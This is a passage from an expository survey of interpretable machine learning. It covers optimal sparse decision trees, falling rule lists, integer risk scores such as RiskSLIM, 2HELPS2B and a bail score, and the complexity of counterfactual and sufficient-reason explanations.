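*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first training a black box, usually a boosted tree ensemble, on the same data. The algorithm uses the ensemble to guess which thresholds on continuous features are worth trying, how deep the tree needs to be, and how low the error can go. It takes the ensemble's errors on a group of cases as a lower bound on the tree's errors, assuming that a small tree will not make fewer. If that assumption is wrong, the search may discard the optimal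 tree. The finished tree can be read without the ensemble.

The same paper compares GOSDT plus guessing with OCT, a commercial program for optimal trees, on the COMPAS data and on credit data from FICO. The ensemble had 40 one-test trees. Test accuracy was similar, but GOSDT generally reached it sooner. The larger OCT trees seemed to overfit, since their training accuracy kept rising while their test accuracy did not.

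### Careful near the root, greedy near the leaves

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar and colleagues estimate that a full search could require solving around (2*k*)<sup>*d*</sup> subproblems in the worst case, for *k* yes-or-no features and a depth of *d*. Their data on bicycle hire in Washington have 99 such features, so a search for trees of depth five could involve about 300 billion subproblems.

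The SPLIT algorithm concentrates its search on the top of the tree, where a thorough search makes the most difference. With a maximum depth of five, it compares all combinations of tests in the top two levels, assuming that a greedy algorithm will fill in the rest. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. This second step takes little computation because the top is fixed and each lower part covers only some of the cases. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, chooses one test at a time. It grows the rest of the tree greedily for each candidate test, keeps the test whose complete tree has the best score, and repeats the process in both branches.

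A poor choice near the leaves does little damage, since few tests come after it. To check this, the researchers listed large numbers of near-optimal trees for six datasets and found that the tests a greedy algorithm would have chosen generally became more common towards the leaves. Greedy choices near the root can be disastrous. The researchers prove that for some data a purely greedy tree is hardly better than a coin toss, while SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate. The example with features A, B and C shows how this can happen.

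The researchers tested the algorithms on datasets of about 2,600 to 581,000 cases, with 39 to 99 yes-or-no features. On the bicycle data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, LicketySPLIT about one, and GOSDT roughly 1,000. GOSDT had a time limit of 1,200 seconds. When λ was so high that the best tree had only a few leaves, GOSDT also finished in about a second and was sometimes the fastest.

With λ = 0.001, SPLIT's trees scored within about 0.001 of the optimum, equivalent to one extra error per 1,000 training cases. By this measure, Rudin and colleagues' goal of near-greedy speed is achievable for trees of depth five if the user doesn't need a proof of optimality.

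### Fewer features and fewer cases

In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) shrink the data but keep the search exact. If the algorithm may use only 20 features, many people who differed only on the other features become identical. The program merges them into a single record and stores the number of people it represents. If a tree misclassifies a record that represents 40 people, that counts as 40 errors, so merging doesn't change any tree's training error.

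Merging alone made an existing algorithm, STreeD, up to 121 times faster, though this was an extreme case. On the COMPAS data, the average speed-up was 2.4 times, and the merged version was faster in 23 of 30 paired runs.

Choosing which 20 features to use is harder. Adaptive STreeD starts with those that a random forest ranks as most important and finds the best tree for them. It then keeps the features in that tree, replaces the others with new candidates suggested by greedy trees, and searches again. Each search can find the optimal tree for its 20 features, but a different 20 might give a better one.

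The researchers used five datasets with 10,459 to 786,363 cases and 230 to 758 yes-or-no features, and allowed each run 600 seconds. The median run times were:

| Maximum depth | Adaptive STreeD | STreeD with all features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 13 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 4 | 18 seconds | 607 seconds (many runs reached a limit) |
| 5 | 42 seconds | no tree within the limits |
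| 6 | 95 seconds | no tree within the limits |
| 7 | 224 seconds | no tree within the limits |

At depths two to four, where both methods produced trees, the adaptive version averaged 0.06 percentage points lower in training accuracy and 0.08 points higher in test accuracy.

The deeper trees were of limited use. Average training accuracy rose from 80.1 per cent at depth four to 81.0 per cent at depth seven, but test accuracy was highest at depth three, four or five, depending on the dataset. A tree of depth seven can also have up to 128 leaves, too many for anyone to want to read in full, so these results are more about computing speed than about readable models.

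### Falling rule lists and falling trees

For users who need to find the most urgent cases quickly, the order of the rules matters as well as their number. A falling rule list gives a risk for each rule instead of a yes or no, with the risks decreasing from top to bottom. A hypothetical hospital list might read: if blood pressure is very low, the risk is 60 per cent; otherwise, if the patient is over 80, it is 30 per cent; otherwise, it is 5 per cent. A doctor can identify the patients at highest risk by checking only the first rule.

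Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, note that earlier algorithms for such lists could not guarantee an optimal result and needed a large set of ready-made rules. They extend the idea to trees. If a test has a leaf on one side and further tests on the other, the risk at that leaf must be at least as high as at every leaf below those further tests. Their algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises the training error plus a penalty for each test that has further tests on *both* sides. A high penalty produces a rule list, and a low one allows the model to branch where this reduces errors enough. The penalty does not limit the length of a list, so a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases per leaf keep the model small.

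Falling trees had lower test error than falling rule lists on most of the 21 datasets. Averaged over all the near-optimal models the algorithm found, test error on the COMPAS data was 33.1 per cent for trees and 34.9 per cent for rule lists. On a dataset of car ratings, it was 14.1 per cent for trees and 37.6 per cent for rule lists. The rule lists were at a disadvantage in this comparison because each rule could test only one feature, whereas rules in CORELS can combine two.

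The falling trees usually took fewer tests than ordinary small trees to reach a prediction for a positive case, but they were often less accurate. On the mushroom data, the average fell from 3.6 tests to 2.5, while the test error rose from 0.7 to 3.0 per cent. On the two recidivism datasets, the falling trees took more tests. For COMPAS, positive cases needed 3.0 tests in a falling tree and 2.7 in an ordinary one, with almost the same error. The falling order still makes it clear which leaves carry the highest risk, even when those leaves take more tests to reach.

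### What "optimal" covers

An optimal rule list or tree has the best possible score on the training data, but it may not be the best on new cases. When Babbar and colleagues varied how many levels SPLIT searched thoroughly, the setting with the shortest run time had a slightly worse training score but sometimes a better test score. The risk of overfitting is limited for very small models, because they have little room to match chance patterns. Lin and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees on test error are tightest for simple models with low training error.

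Which list is optimal also depends on λ, and no proof shows which λ is right. For the weapon searches, Angelino and colleagues found a two-rule list with λ = 0.01. It predicts a weapon if the police saw a suspicious object or if the stop took place on public transport. With λ = 0.005, the optimal list has two more rules, one for public housing and one for Manhattan. Each list is optimal for its own λ, so a developer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as test error or how many rules users will accept.

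Researchers also choose the conditions before the search. ProPublica had grouped people as under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Angelino and colleagues used narrower bands for young people, which made it possible for CORELS to produce a rule about men aged 18 to 20. In one version they also included conditions on race, but none of the optimal lists contained one. Race did not improve the score enough to justify using it alongside age, sex and record, but the predictions may still be related to race.

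Continuous features such as income or blood pressure make this choice harder, because every value in the data is a possible threshold. When Babbar and colleagues turned every threshold into a yes-or-no feature, samples of 2,000 cases produced between 3,000 and 5,000 features. Some programs for optimal trees therefore leave out thresholds between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Such a threshold separates nothing by itself, but it may be useful in combination with a second feature. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features on which the best tree is 93.5 per cent accurate with all thresholds and 92.2 per cent accurate without the omitted ones, so each tree is optimal for the thresholds its algorithm was allowed to use.

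Using an ensemble to help choose thresholds seems to lose less in practice. On the 2,000-case samples, it left SPLIT with 40 to 60 features, and the training score was almost the same as with the full set.

### Small changes in the data

Many different lists can have almost the same score, so a small change in the training data can change which of them is optimal. Angelino and colleagues fitted ten recidivism lists to training sets, any two of which had eight-ninths of their cases in common. Seven of the lists resembled the three-rule recidivism model, except that the second rule covered only people aged 21 or 22. The other three resembled a list with one more rule, which predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For a 24-year-old with two prior offences, the shorter list therefore predicts no arrest and the longer one predicts arrest, although each is optimal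 for its own training data.

The researchers consider these lists relatively stable because most of the rules appear in all of them. Smaller values of λ produced longer lists that varied more between training sets.

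## Point scores and rules short enough to memorise

A scoring system, unlike a rule list, requires the reader to check every item, add up the points, and look up the total in a table. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published one of the first such systems, by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men from three prisons and listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and number of previous offences. Each factor in a man's favour earned him one point. According to Schuessler, only one of the 68 men with 16 points or more (1.5 per cent) violated parole. The board could therefore estimate a new prisoner's risk from how often earlier men with similar totals had violated parole. Some of the factors would be unacceptable today. Rudin notes that they included being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

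*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives CHADS<sub>2</sub> as a medical example of a point score. It estimates the yearly risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
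|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A woman of 78 with diabetes and high blood pressure has three points, so her risk is 5.9 per cent. With an earlier stroke she would have five points and a risk of 12.5 per cent. The score's name lists the items in order, so a doctor who remembers the name also remembers the points.

### Why rounding can go wrong

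A panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS<sub>2</sub>. The other traditional method is to fit a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then round the rest. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six weights. The last row below shows the result of multiplying them all by 3.4 before rounding, which makes the largest 5.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
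|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Rounded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled and rounded | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Plain rounding removes features 4 to 6. A person with all three used to get a total of 0.85 from them, about as much as from feature 2 alone, and now gets zero.

Rescaling keeps these features but makes every total too large. If the model has no other terms, a person with only feature 1 has a risk of 81 per cent under the fitted weights and 99 per cent under the rescaled ones. Dividing the total by 3.4 before converting it to a risk would correct this, but 3.4 may not be the best of the infinitely many possible multipliers. The fitted weights are also a poor starting point, because a penalty strong enough to remove most features shrinks the remaining weights too.

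### Choosing whole-number points directly

RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's method, avoids rounding a finished model by searching among whole-number scores from the start. Like CORELS, it minimises a measure of error plus a penalty for size. In Rudin's version, each feature's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and the quantity to minimise is

average of log(1 + exp(−*ys*)) + λ × number of non-zero points.

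Here *s* is a person's total, including any constant, and *y* is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The first term is the logistic loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened. An event with a predicted risk of 88 per cent adds 0.13 to the sum, and one with a predicted risk of 12 per cent adds 2.1. A count of wrong yes-or-no answers would treat predictions of 51 and 99 per cent alike, although a doctor might act on them differently.

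The search splits the possible scores into regions, such as those that give old age at most one point and those that give it at least two. It uses lower bounds to discard regions that cannot contain a better score, as CORELS does with unfinished lists. To save time, it replaces the curved loss function with flat planes that touch it from below. This keeps the bounds valid, and adding planes tightens them. The search uses the training data only when it adds a plane, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases.

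Older algorithms of this type had to solve an integer programming problem in full before adding each cutting plane. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, one of them stalled at the 86th round and had found only a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM found a score within 10 per cent of the optimum after nine minutes and the optimal one after about four hours.

Ustun and Rudin also compared RiskSLIM with rounding on six real datasets, including one on rearrest after prison and one on whether a person earns over $50,000. They allowed each model at most five features and points from −5 to 5. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the event's actual rate among people with the same score.

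| Method | Rearrest: AUC | Rearrest: calibration error | Income: AUC | Income: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0.555 | 7.3% | 0.787 | 10.5% |
| Rescaling and rounding | 0.692 | 24.2% | 0.813 | 19.5% |
| One point per feature, plus or minus | 0.698 | 21.8% | 0.814 | 25.4% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% | 0.854 | 2.6% |

On the rearrest data, plain rounding left a single feature. The other two shortcuts ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM, but their predicted risks were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Exact search therefore matters most when people use the risk itself and not just the ranking. Within its 20-minute limit, RiskSLIM proved its score optimal on two of the six datasets. On a dataset of spam e-mails, it could show only that no other score would bring the quantity being minimised more than 28 per cent below the value it had found.

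FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, finishes within minutes but does not prove that its solution is optimal. It first builds a model with ordinary decimal weights by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then looks for other sets of features that do almost as well. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers on each model and rounds the weights one by one, accounting for the effect on the loss each time. The risk is 1/(1 + exp(−total/*m*)), where *m* is the multiplier. Users don't need to know *m*, because it only changes the percentages in the printed table.

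The user gets a collection of scores to choose from. Two of the scores for breast lesions share four items: an irregular shape (4 points), a circumscribed margin (−5), a spiculated margin (2) and an age of 60 or over (3). The first score also subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the second adds one for an age of 45 or over. Their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859, but for a patient of 50 with an irregular lesion and none of the other shape or margin features, the first score gives a 50 per cent risk of cancer and the second gives 65 per cent. There may be medical reasons to prefer one score, but the AUCs are too close to help much with the choice.

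### A learned score for seizures

Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will have a seizure. Many such seizures are visible only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They used RiskSLIM to fit the score to 5,427 recordings with 87 possible features. They allowed at most six items and did not let any known risk factor lower the score.

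Five items are worth one point each:

- a rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz;
- isolated epileptic discharges;
- any of three specified patterns;
- fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern;
- an earlier seizure.

The sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic discharges, is worth two. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + exp(3 − total)), so a patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges, who has two points, has a risk of 27 per cent. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

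*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on the records of 2,111 other patients at six medical centres.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Among the new patients, the calibration error was 4.0 per cent, below the 5 per cent limit the researchers had set for clinical use, and the AUC was 0.804. In the original data these figures were 2.7 per cent and 0.819. The score slightly underestimated the risk for patients with one or more points. Seizures were more common among the new patients (22 per cent, against 12.5 per cent in the original data).

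The score was about as well calibrated when the researchers used only the first hour of the recording. They recommend stopping after that hour if the score is 0, continuing for 12 hours if it is 1, and for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. They worked from past records, so they could check the predictions but not whether patients do better when doctors follow this advice.

The hospital later wanted a version with at most four items and several other restrictions. RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801, while the best one produced by rounding methods had an AUC of about 0.75. A developer who had tried only rounding might have attributed the whole loss in AUC to the restrictions.

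A short score is also easy to apply to questions it was not made for. In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) used the 2HELPS2B score on 33 patients who had not woken properly after sedation. Four of the nine patients with two or more points showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. The researchers warn that these are too few cases to validate the score as a predictor of recovery.

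### Select, regress and round

*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) proposes a recipe that anyone with basic statistical training can follow. The analyst selects a few features, adding at each step the one that most improves the model, and then fits a penalised logistic regression to those features alone. Finally, the analyst rescales the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 3 or 10, and rounds them.

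They applied a version of this to bail. The score uses two features, which they chose themselves, to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date.

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26 to 30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31 to 50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Suppose a court releases people without bail if they score below 10.5. A 23-year-old defendant who has missed one court date scores 12 and would have to pay bail. At 28, the same defendant would score 10 and be released without bail.

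The data covered 165,000 non-violent cases. Judges had released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants missed a court date. The researchers estimate that the rule would release 84 per cent, with 13.6 per cent missing a date. A random forest with 64 features did almost exactly as well as the two-feature score.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this with another model. Judges may also have noticed traits that are not in the records. If such a trait doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of missing a court date, the estimates would typically shift by about half a percentage point.

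The researchers also tested the full method on 22 public datasets. With at most five features and weights from −3 to 3, its average AUC was 0.87, similar to logistic regression with all the features (38 on average). A random forest reached 0.92. Rounding the weights lowered AUC by less than one percentage point, so most of the gap between the method and the random forest had other causes.

On the same datasets, select-regress-and-round and SLIM, an older relative of RiskSLIM that optimises yes-or-no answers, were both right 86 per cent of the time on average, although SLIM had up to six hours per model. This result seems compatible with Rudin's view that rounding tends to give inaccurate models, because the two sides measured different things. Jung and colleagues looked at rankings and yes-or-no decisions, where Ustun and Rudin also found that some rounded scores did well. The large errors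 in Ustun and Rudin's comparison were in the predicted risks.

### Equal weights

Burgess gave every factor one point. Schuessler reports that critics objected almost immediately, because some factors predict parole violations better than others. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that linear models with equal weights often predict about as well as models with fitted weights, provided each feature counts in the right direction. The rearrest results above are consistent with this finding, with an AUC of 0.698 for equal weights and 0.699 for RiskSLIM.

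Jung and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat simplifying a model as adding random noise to its scores. If the original scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of the same width, then

new AUC = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(old AUC) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. An AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.87 when γ is 0.25, and to 0.82 when γ is 1. Moderate errors in the weights therefore do little damage to the ranking. The formula does not apply if the simplification removes an important feature, because the resulting errors are not random: they tend to lower the scores of positive cases more than those of negative ones.

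### Rules that fit in a sentence

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, studies rules that a shop assistant could state in conversation, such as sending an offer to customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days. The whole rule has to fit in that one sentence, which can't be a summary of a more complicated rule. An algorithm tries combinations of clauses, joined by "and" or "or", and keeps the most profitable combination.

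The data came from a trial of 176,961 households in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to some of them, chosen at random. The best three-clause rule selects customers who were in the top half of Christmas spenders over two years but not in the top half of spring spenders, or who were in the bottom half of spenders during the last holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the best black box, but 38 cents more than sending everyone the discount. Zhang also shows that searching for a rule directly is more profitable than training a black box and then finding the rule that best imitates it.

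Even a sentence with three clauses can be ambiguous, so the retailer would have to word it carefully. Someone who spent little both at Christmas and during the promotion gets the discount if the last clause stands alone, but not if the Christmas condition applies to everything after it.

*How Simple Can It Get?* starts from an equation and simplifies it in stages. The equation multiplies the features together, each raised to a fitted power, and converts the result into a risk. For loan defaults it had 42 features. The researchers first cut these to about seven. They then made three simpler versions:

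- a "directional rule", which keeps the exact feature values but gives every feature the same power, positive or negative;
- a scorecard, which replaces each value with a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points;
- a tally, which counts how many of the conditions hold.

Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of cases that are positive.

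| Data | Guessing | Shortened equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Online shopping fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit-card default | 0.221 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |

Dropping the weaker features barely reduced accuracy. Giving the features equal weights also did little harm on two of these datasets, in line with Dawes's finding, but it noticeably reduced accuracy on the loan data. Using yes-or-no conditions reduced accuracy substantially on every dataset. The researchers split every numerical feature at its median rather than searching for the best threshold, so these figures do not show how well a carefully fitted scorecard would perform.

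A tally can make a weak feature decisive, as one of the fraud rules shows. In the equation, the number of accounts sharing an internet address has a power of 0.56, and the customer's sex has a power of only 0.01. The tally flags a purchase only if all four of its conditions hold, and one condition is that the customer is of a particular sex, so it never flags anybody of the other sex.

In a survey of 36 people, 92 to 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a given feature affected the prediction, for the equation as well as the simpler versions. The question was probably too easy to separate them, but people rated all three simpler versions easier to understand than the equation. Respondents from finance and risk management preferred the directional rule in 57 per cent of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29 per cent. AI researchers preferred a scorecard or tally in 72 per cent and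 the directional rule in 18 per cent. The groups had only 14 and 20 members, and nobody saw how accurate the versions were.

The directional rule may have gained its popularity by giving up some precision. Its printed form predicts default when, for example, "total interest received is high" and "total payment is low", but it gives no numbers. A reader can tell which way each feature pushes the prediction but cannot work out what the model predicts for a particular borrower.

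## Answering what-if questions about a model

Weld and Bansal use what-if questions as their test of an intelligible model. The three-rule recidivism model gives exact answers to these questions, which a directional rule does not. But there are several kinds of what-if question, and a type of model that suits one kind may be awkward for another.

### Three questions about the three-rule model

The simplest question is what the model would predict after a change. If the 22-year-old man with two prior offences had only one, the prediction would change from arrest to no arrest. If he had four, rule 2 would also not apply to him, but rule 3, which covers people with more than three, would, so the model would still predict arrest. A reader who checked only rule 2 would wrongly expect a prediction of no arrest.

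Someone who wants a different prediction will ask for the smallest change that reverses it. For this man, changing one feature is enough. The prediction would reverse if he had one fewer prior offence or were two years older, but changing his sex would make no difference. Whether two years is a smaller change than one offence depends on the measure, so theoretical work usually counts only the number of features that change.

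The third question is which inputs are enough to determine the prediction. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are. For anyone with five prior offences, that number alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction of arrest, even though the list tests age and sex first. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences matches rule 1, but the prediction would be the same if he were 50, or a woman. Any number of prior offences above three also guarantees a prediction of arrest.

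All the inputs together are always a sufficient reason for a prediction, but not an informative one. Researchers therefore look for *minimal* reasons, which stop being sufficient if any input is left out. The prediction of "no arrest" for a woman of 40 with one prior offence has two minimal reasons. One is her record and age, which guarantee that prediction for either sex. The other is her record and sex, which guarantee it at any age. Her record alone is not enough, because the model predicts arrest for a man of 19 with one prior offence.

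A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. For the 19-year-old man with five prior offences, "aged 19 and male" is minimal because neither his age nor his sex is enough alone. His number of prior offences is a smaller reason because it uses only one input.

A sufficient reason for a prediction must include at least one feature from every change that would reverse it. There are two minimal ways to reverse the prediction for the woman of 40: change her record, or change her age and sex together. A minimal sufficient reason therefore consists of her record and either her age or her sex, which gives the two reasons above. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use this relationship to list all the minimal reasons and all the minimal changes for a prediction.

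### How hard the questions are for a computer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use questions like these to compare types of model. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor could explain the rejection by giving a smallest change, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas, that would have led the software to accept the paper. The editor could instead give a sufficient reason, such as that the software rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font below 11 points. A third explanation is that the software accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

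The last answer is a count of how many possible combinations of the unknown features lead to a positive output, given the values of the known ones. Suppose we know only that a person is 22, and the number of prior offences can range from zero to nine. The three-rule model predicts arrest for eight of the ten possible numbers, for men and women alike, so the count is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. This is a probability only if all combinations are equally common, which they are not in real records.

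The researchers call one type of model more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first type. They compare tree-like models, linear models that give a yes-or-no answer, and neural networks, all with yes-or-no features. The tree-like models include decision trees and diagrams in which branches can rejoin, provided no path tests the same feature twice.

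| Question | Tree-like model | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs is sufficient | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Number of combinations with a positive output | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

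"Easy" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No algorithm can solve every case of the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems that fast unless P = NP. Most researchers believe that the other two classes contain even harder problems.

By this definition, trees are more interpretable than neural networks for all these questions, and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks for all of them except counting. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable than the other overall. Barceló and colleagues also show, under an assumption about a finer set of complexity classes, that the smallest change is harder to find in a network with 36 layers than in one with six.

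### Smallest changes in a tree

The algorithm for trees is short enough to run by hand. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) discusses a tree produced by an algorithm for optimal trees. The tree has five yes-or-no features, here called A to E, and eight leaves.

| Leaf | Conditions on the path | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A present | yes |
| 2 | A absent, B present, D present | yes |
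| 3 | A absent, B present, D absent, E present | yes |
| 4 | A absent, B present, D absent, E absent | no |
| 5 | A absent, B absent, C absent | no |
| 6 | A absent, B absent, C present, D present | yes |
| 7 | A absent, B absent, C present, D absent, E present | yes |
| 8 | A absent, B absent, C present, D absent, E absent | no |

Suppose a case has every feature except A. It ends at leaf 2, so the prediction is "yes", and we want the fewest changes that would make it "no". The algorithm works upwards from the leaves, recording at each point in the tree the fewest changes needed to reach a "no" leaf from there. This number is zero at a "no" leaf, and "yes" leaves are ruled out. At each test, the case can continue in its present direction with no change or go the other way with one change, and the algorithm keeps the option with the smaller total.

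On the side where B is present, getting from the test on E to leaf 4 takes one change, to E. Getting there from the test on D above it takes two changes, to D and E. On the side where B is absent, removing C leads straight to leaf 5, so the test on C needs one change. At the test on B, keeping B therefore takes two changes, and removing it also takes two, because C has to be removed as well. Changing A would lead only to a "yes", so the answer for the whole tree is two changes, either to D and E or to B and C.

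For linear models, the algorithm changes the most influential features first. Under the 2HELPS2B seizure score, a patient with two or more points should be monitored for at least 24 hours. A patient with brief bursts (two points), isolated discharges (one) and an earlier seizure (one) has four points. The smallest change that brings the total below two is to remove the bursts and one of the other items. Sufficient reasons are just as easy to find. The bursts alone are sufficient, because they add two points and no item lowers the score.

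Counting the inputs that give a particular result is harder for linear models because the number of different totals can double with every feature. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is easy when the points are small whole numbers, since there are then few possible totals. The 2HELPS2B score has six items, so there are 64 combinations. Only six of these give fewer than two points (no items at all, or a single one-point item), and the other 58 lead to the longer monitoring. A fast algorithm can still approximate the count for linear models with arbitrary weights, but even approximation is hard for neural networks under standard assumptions.

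### Why reasons are harder than changes

A change only has to reach one leaf with the opposite prediction, so an algorithm can consider those leaves separately, but a sufficient reason has to rule out all of them at once. For example, a case with only C and E ends at leaf 7 with a "yes". The presence of E rules out leaves 4 and 8, and the presence of C rules out leaf 5, so C and E together rule out all three "no" leaves. The absence of B also rules out leaf 4. In a large tree, finding the fewest features that rule out every opposite leaf means choosing among many overlapping sets.

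A minimal reason is much easier to find than the smallest one. The algorithm starts with all the features and drops them one by one, putting a feature back if dropping it makes an opposite leaf reachable. For the case with C and E, it can drop A, B and D but has to keep C and E. The result can depend on the order in which it drops features. For the 19-year-old man with five prior offences, dropping the record first leaves age and sex as the reason, instead of the record alone.

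Rule lists lack some of these advantages. In a tree, anyone can find a case that reaches a given leaf by following its path. For a rule list, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any case gets a particular prediction. Suppose every rule in a list predicts "no" and only the last line predicts "yes". To get a "yes", a case must violate at least one condition of every rule, and deciding whether such a case exists is a classic hard problem. The same paper proves that no algorithm can always find even one minimal reason quickly unless P = NP. Rules with several conditions cause the difficulty, since a list whose rules each test one feature is a lopsided tree.

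The rule that decides a case can also be a poor explanation of it. In an example of Marques-Silva's, rule 2 of a seven-rule list predicts 0 if features 2, 4 and 6 are present, and it decides a case in which features 1 and 3 are absent. Its three conditions don't guarantee the prediction, because rule 1 comes first and predicts 1 whenever features 1 and 3 are present. Adding the condition that feature 3 is absent guarantees it. Feature 2 is then unnecessary, because a later rule predicts 0 whenever features 4 and 6 are present and the rules above it don't apply. The full reason for the prediction is that feature 3 is absent and features 4 and 6 are present, a combination that appears nowhere in the list.

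### What worst-case results leave open

These results describe how the work grows with model size, and they have little bearing on models small enough to read. The tree with features A to E has only 32 possible inputs, so a person could write out the prediction for every one and answer any of the questions from that table. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that for rule lists and rule sets, minimal changes and minimal reasons are both hard to find in general. But if the number of rules is small, even the smallest changes and reasons can be found efficiently, however many features there are.

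Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be easy in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva fitted 360 rule lists to 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules per list. They turned each question into a logic formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make the formula true. On a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per list, the program found every minimal reason and every minimal change for every case in the data. The researchers left out lists from methods such as CORELS, partly because these had only a couple of rules, too few to be of interest for the test. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls it a misconception that a problem with a bad worst case must be intractable in practice.

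Even for neural networks, it is mostly large changes that are hard to find. Ordyniak and colleagues note that, for any model, one can look for a small change to the features by trying all the possibilities. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 30 ways to change one feature and 435 ways to change two. A computer can quickly run those 465 cases through a large network, so a developer does not need an interpretable model to find a one- or two-feature change.

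A what-if question that is easy for a computer can still be hard for a person. In the balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a person can work out a prediction with ten comparisons, but the bottom-up algorithm has to visit all 1,023 tests to find the smallest change. For a text model with 5,000 weights, a person would have to rank the weights of all the words that could be added or removed. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they do not present complexity as the definitive measure. Experiments are needed to find out how well people answer what-if questions.

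### Unnecessary conditions in decision trees

The usual explanation of a tree's prediction is the path the case took. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, object that paths often contain features the prediction does not depend on. The path to leaf 7 in the example tree tests all five features, although C and E are enough to determine the prediction. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one unnecessary feature.

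The unnecessary tests come from the branching form, not from careless fitting, because the tree is optimal for its training data and size penalty. The whole tree is equivalent to one sentence: predict "yes" if A is present, or if at least one of B and C is present along with at least one of D and E. A tree has to test these features in some order, and each path includes the failed tests along with the useful ones.

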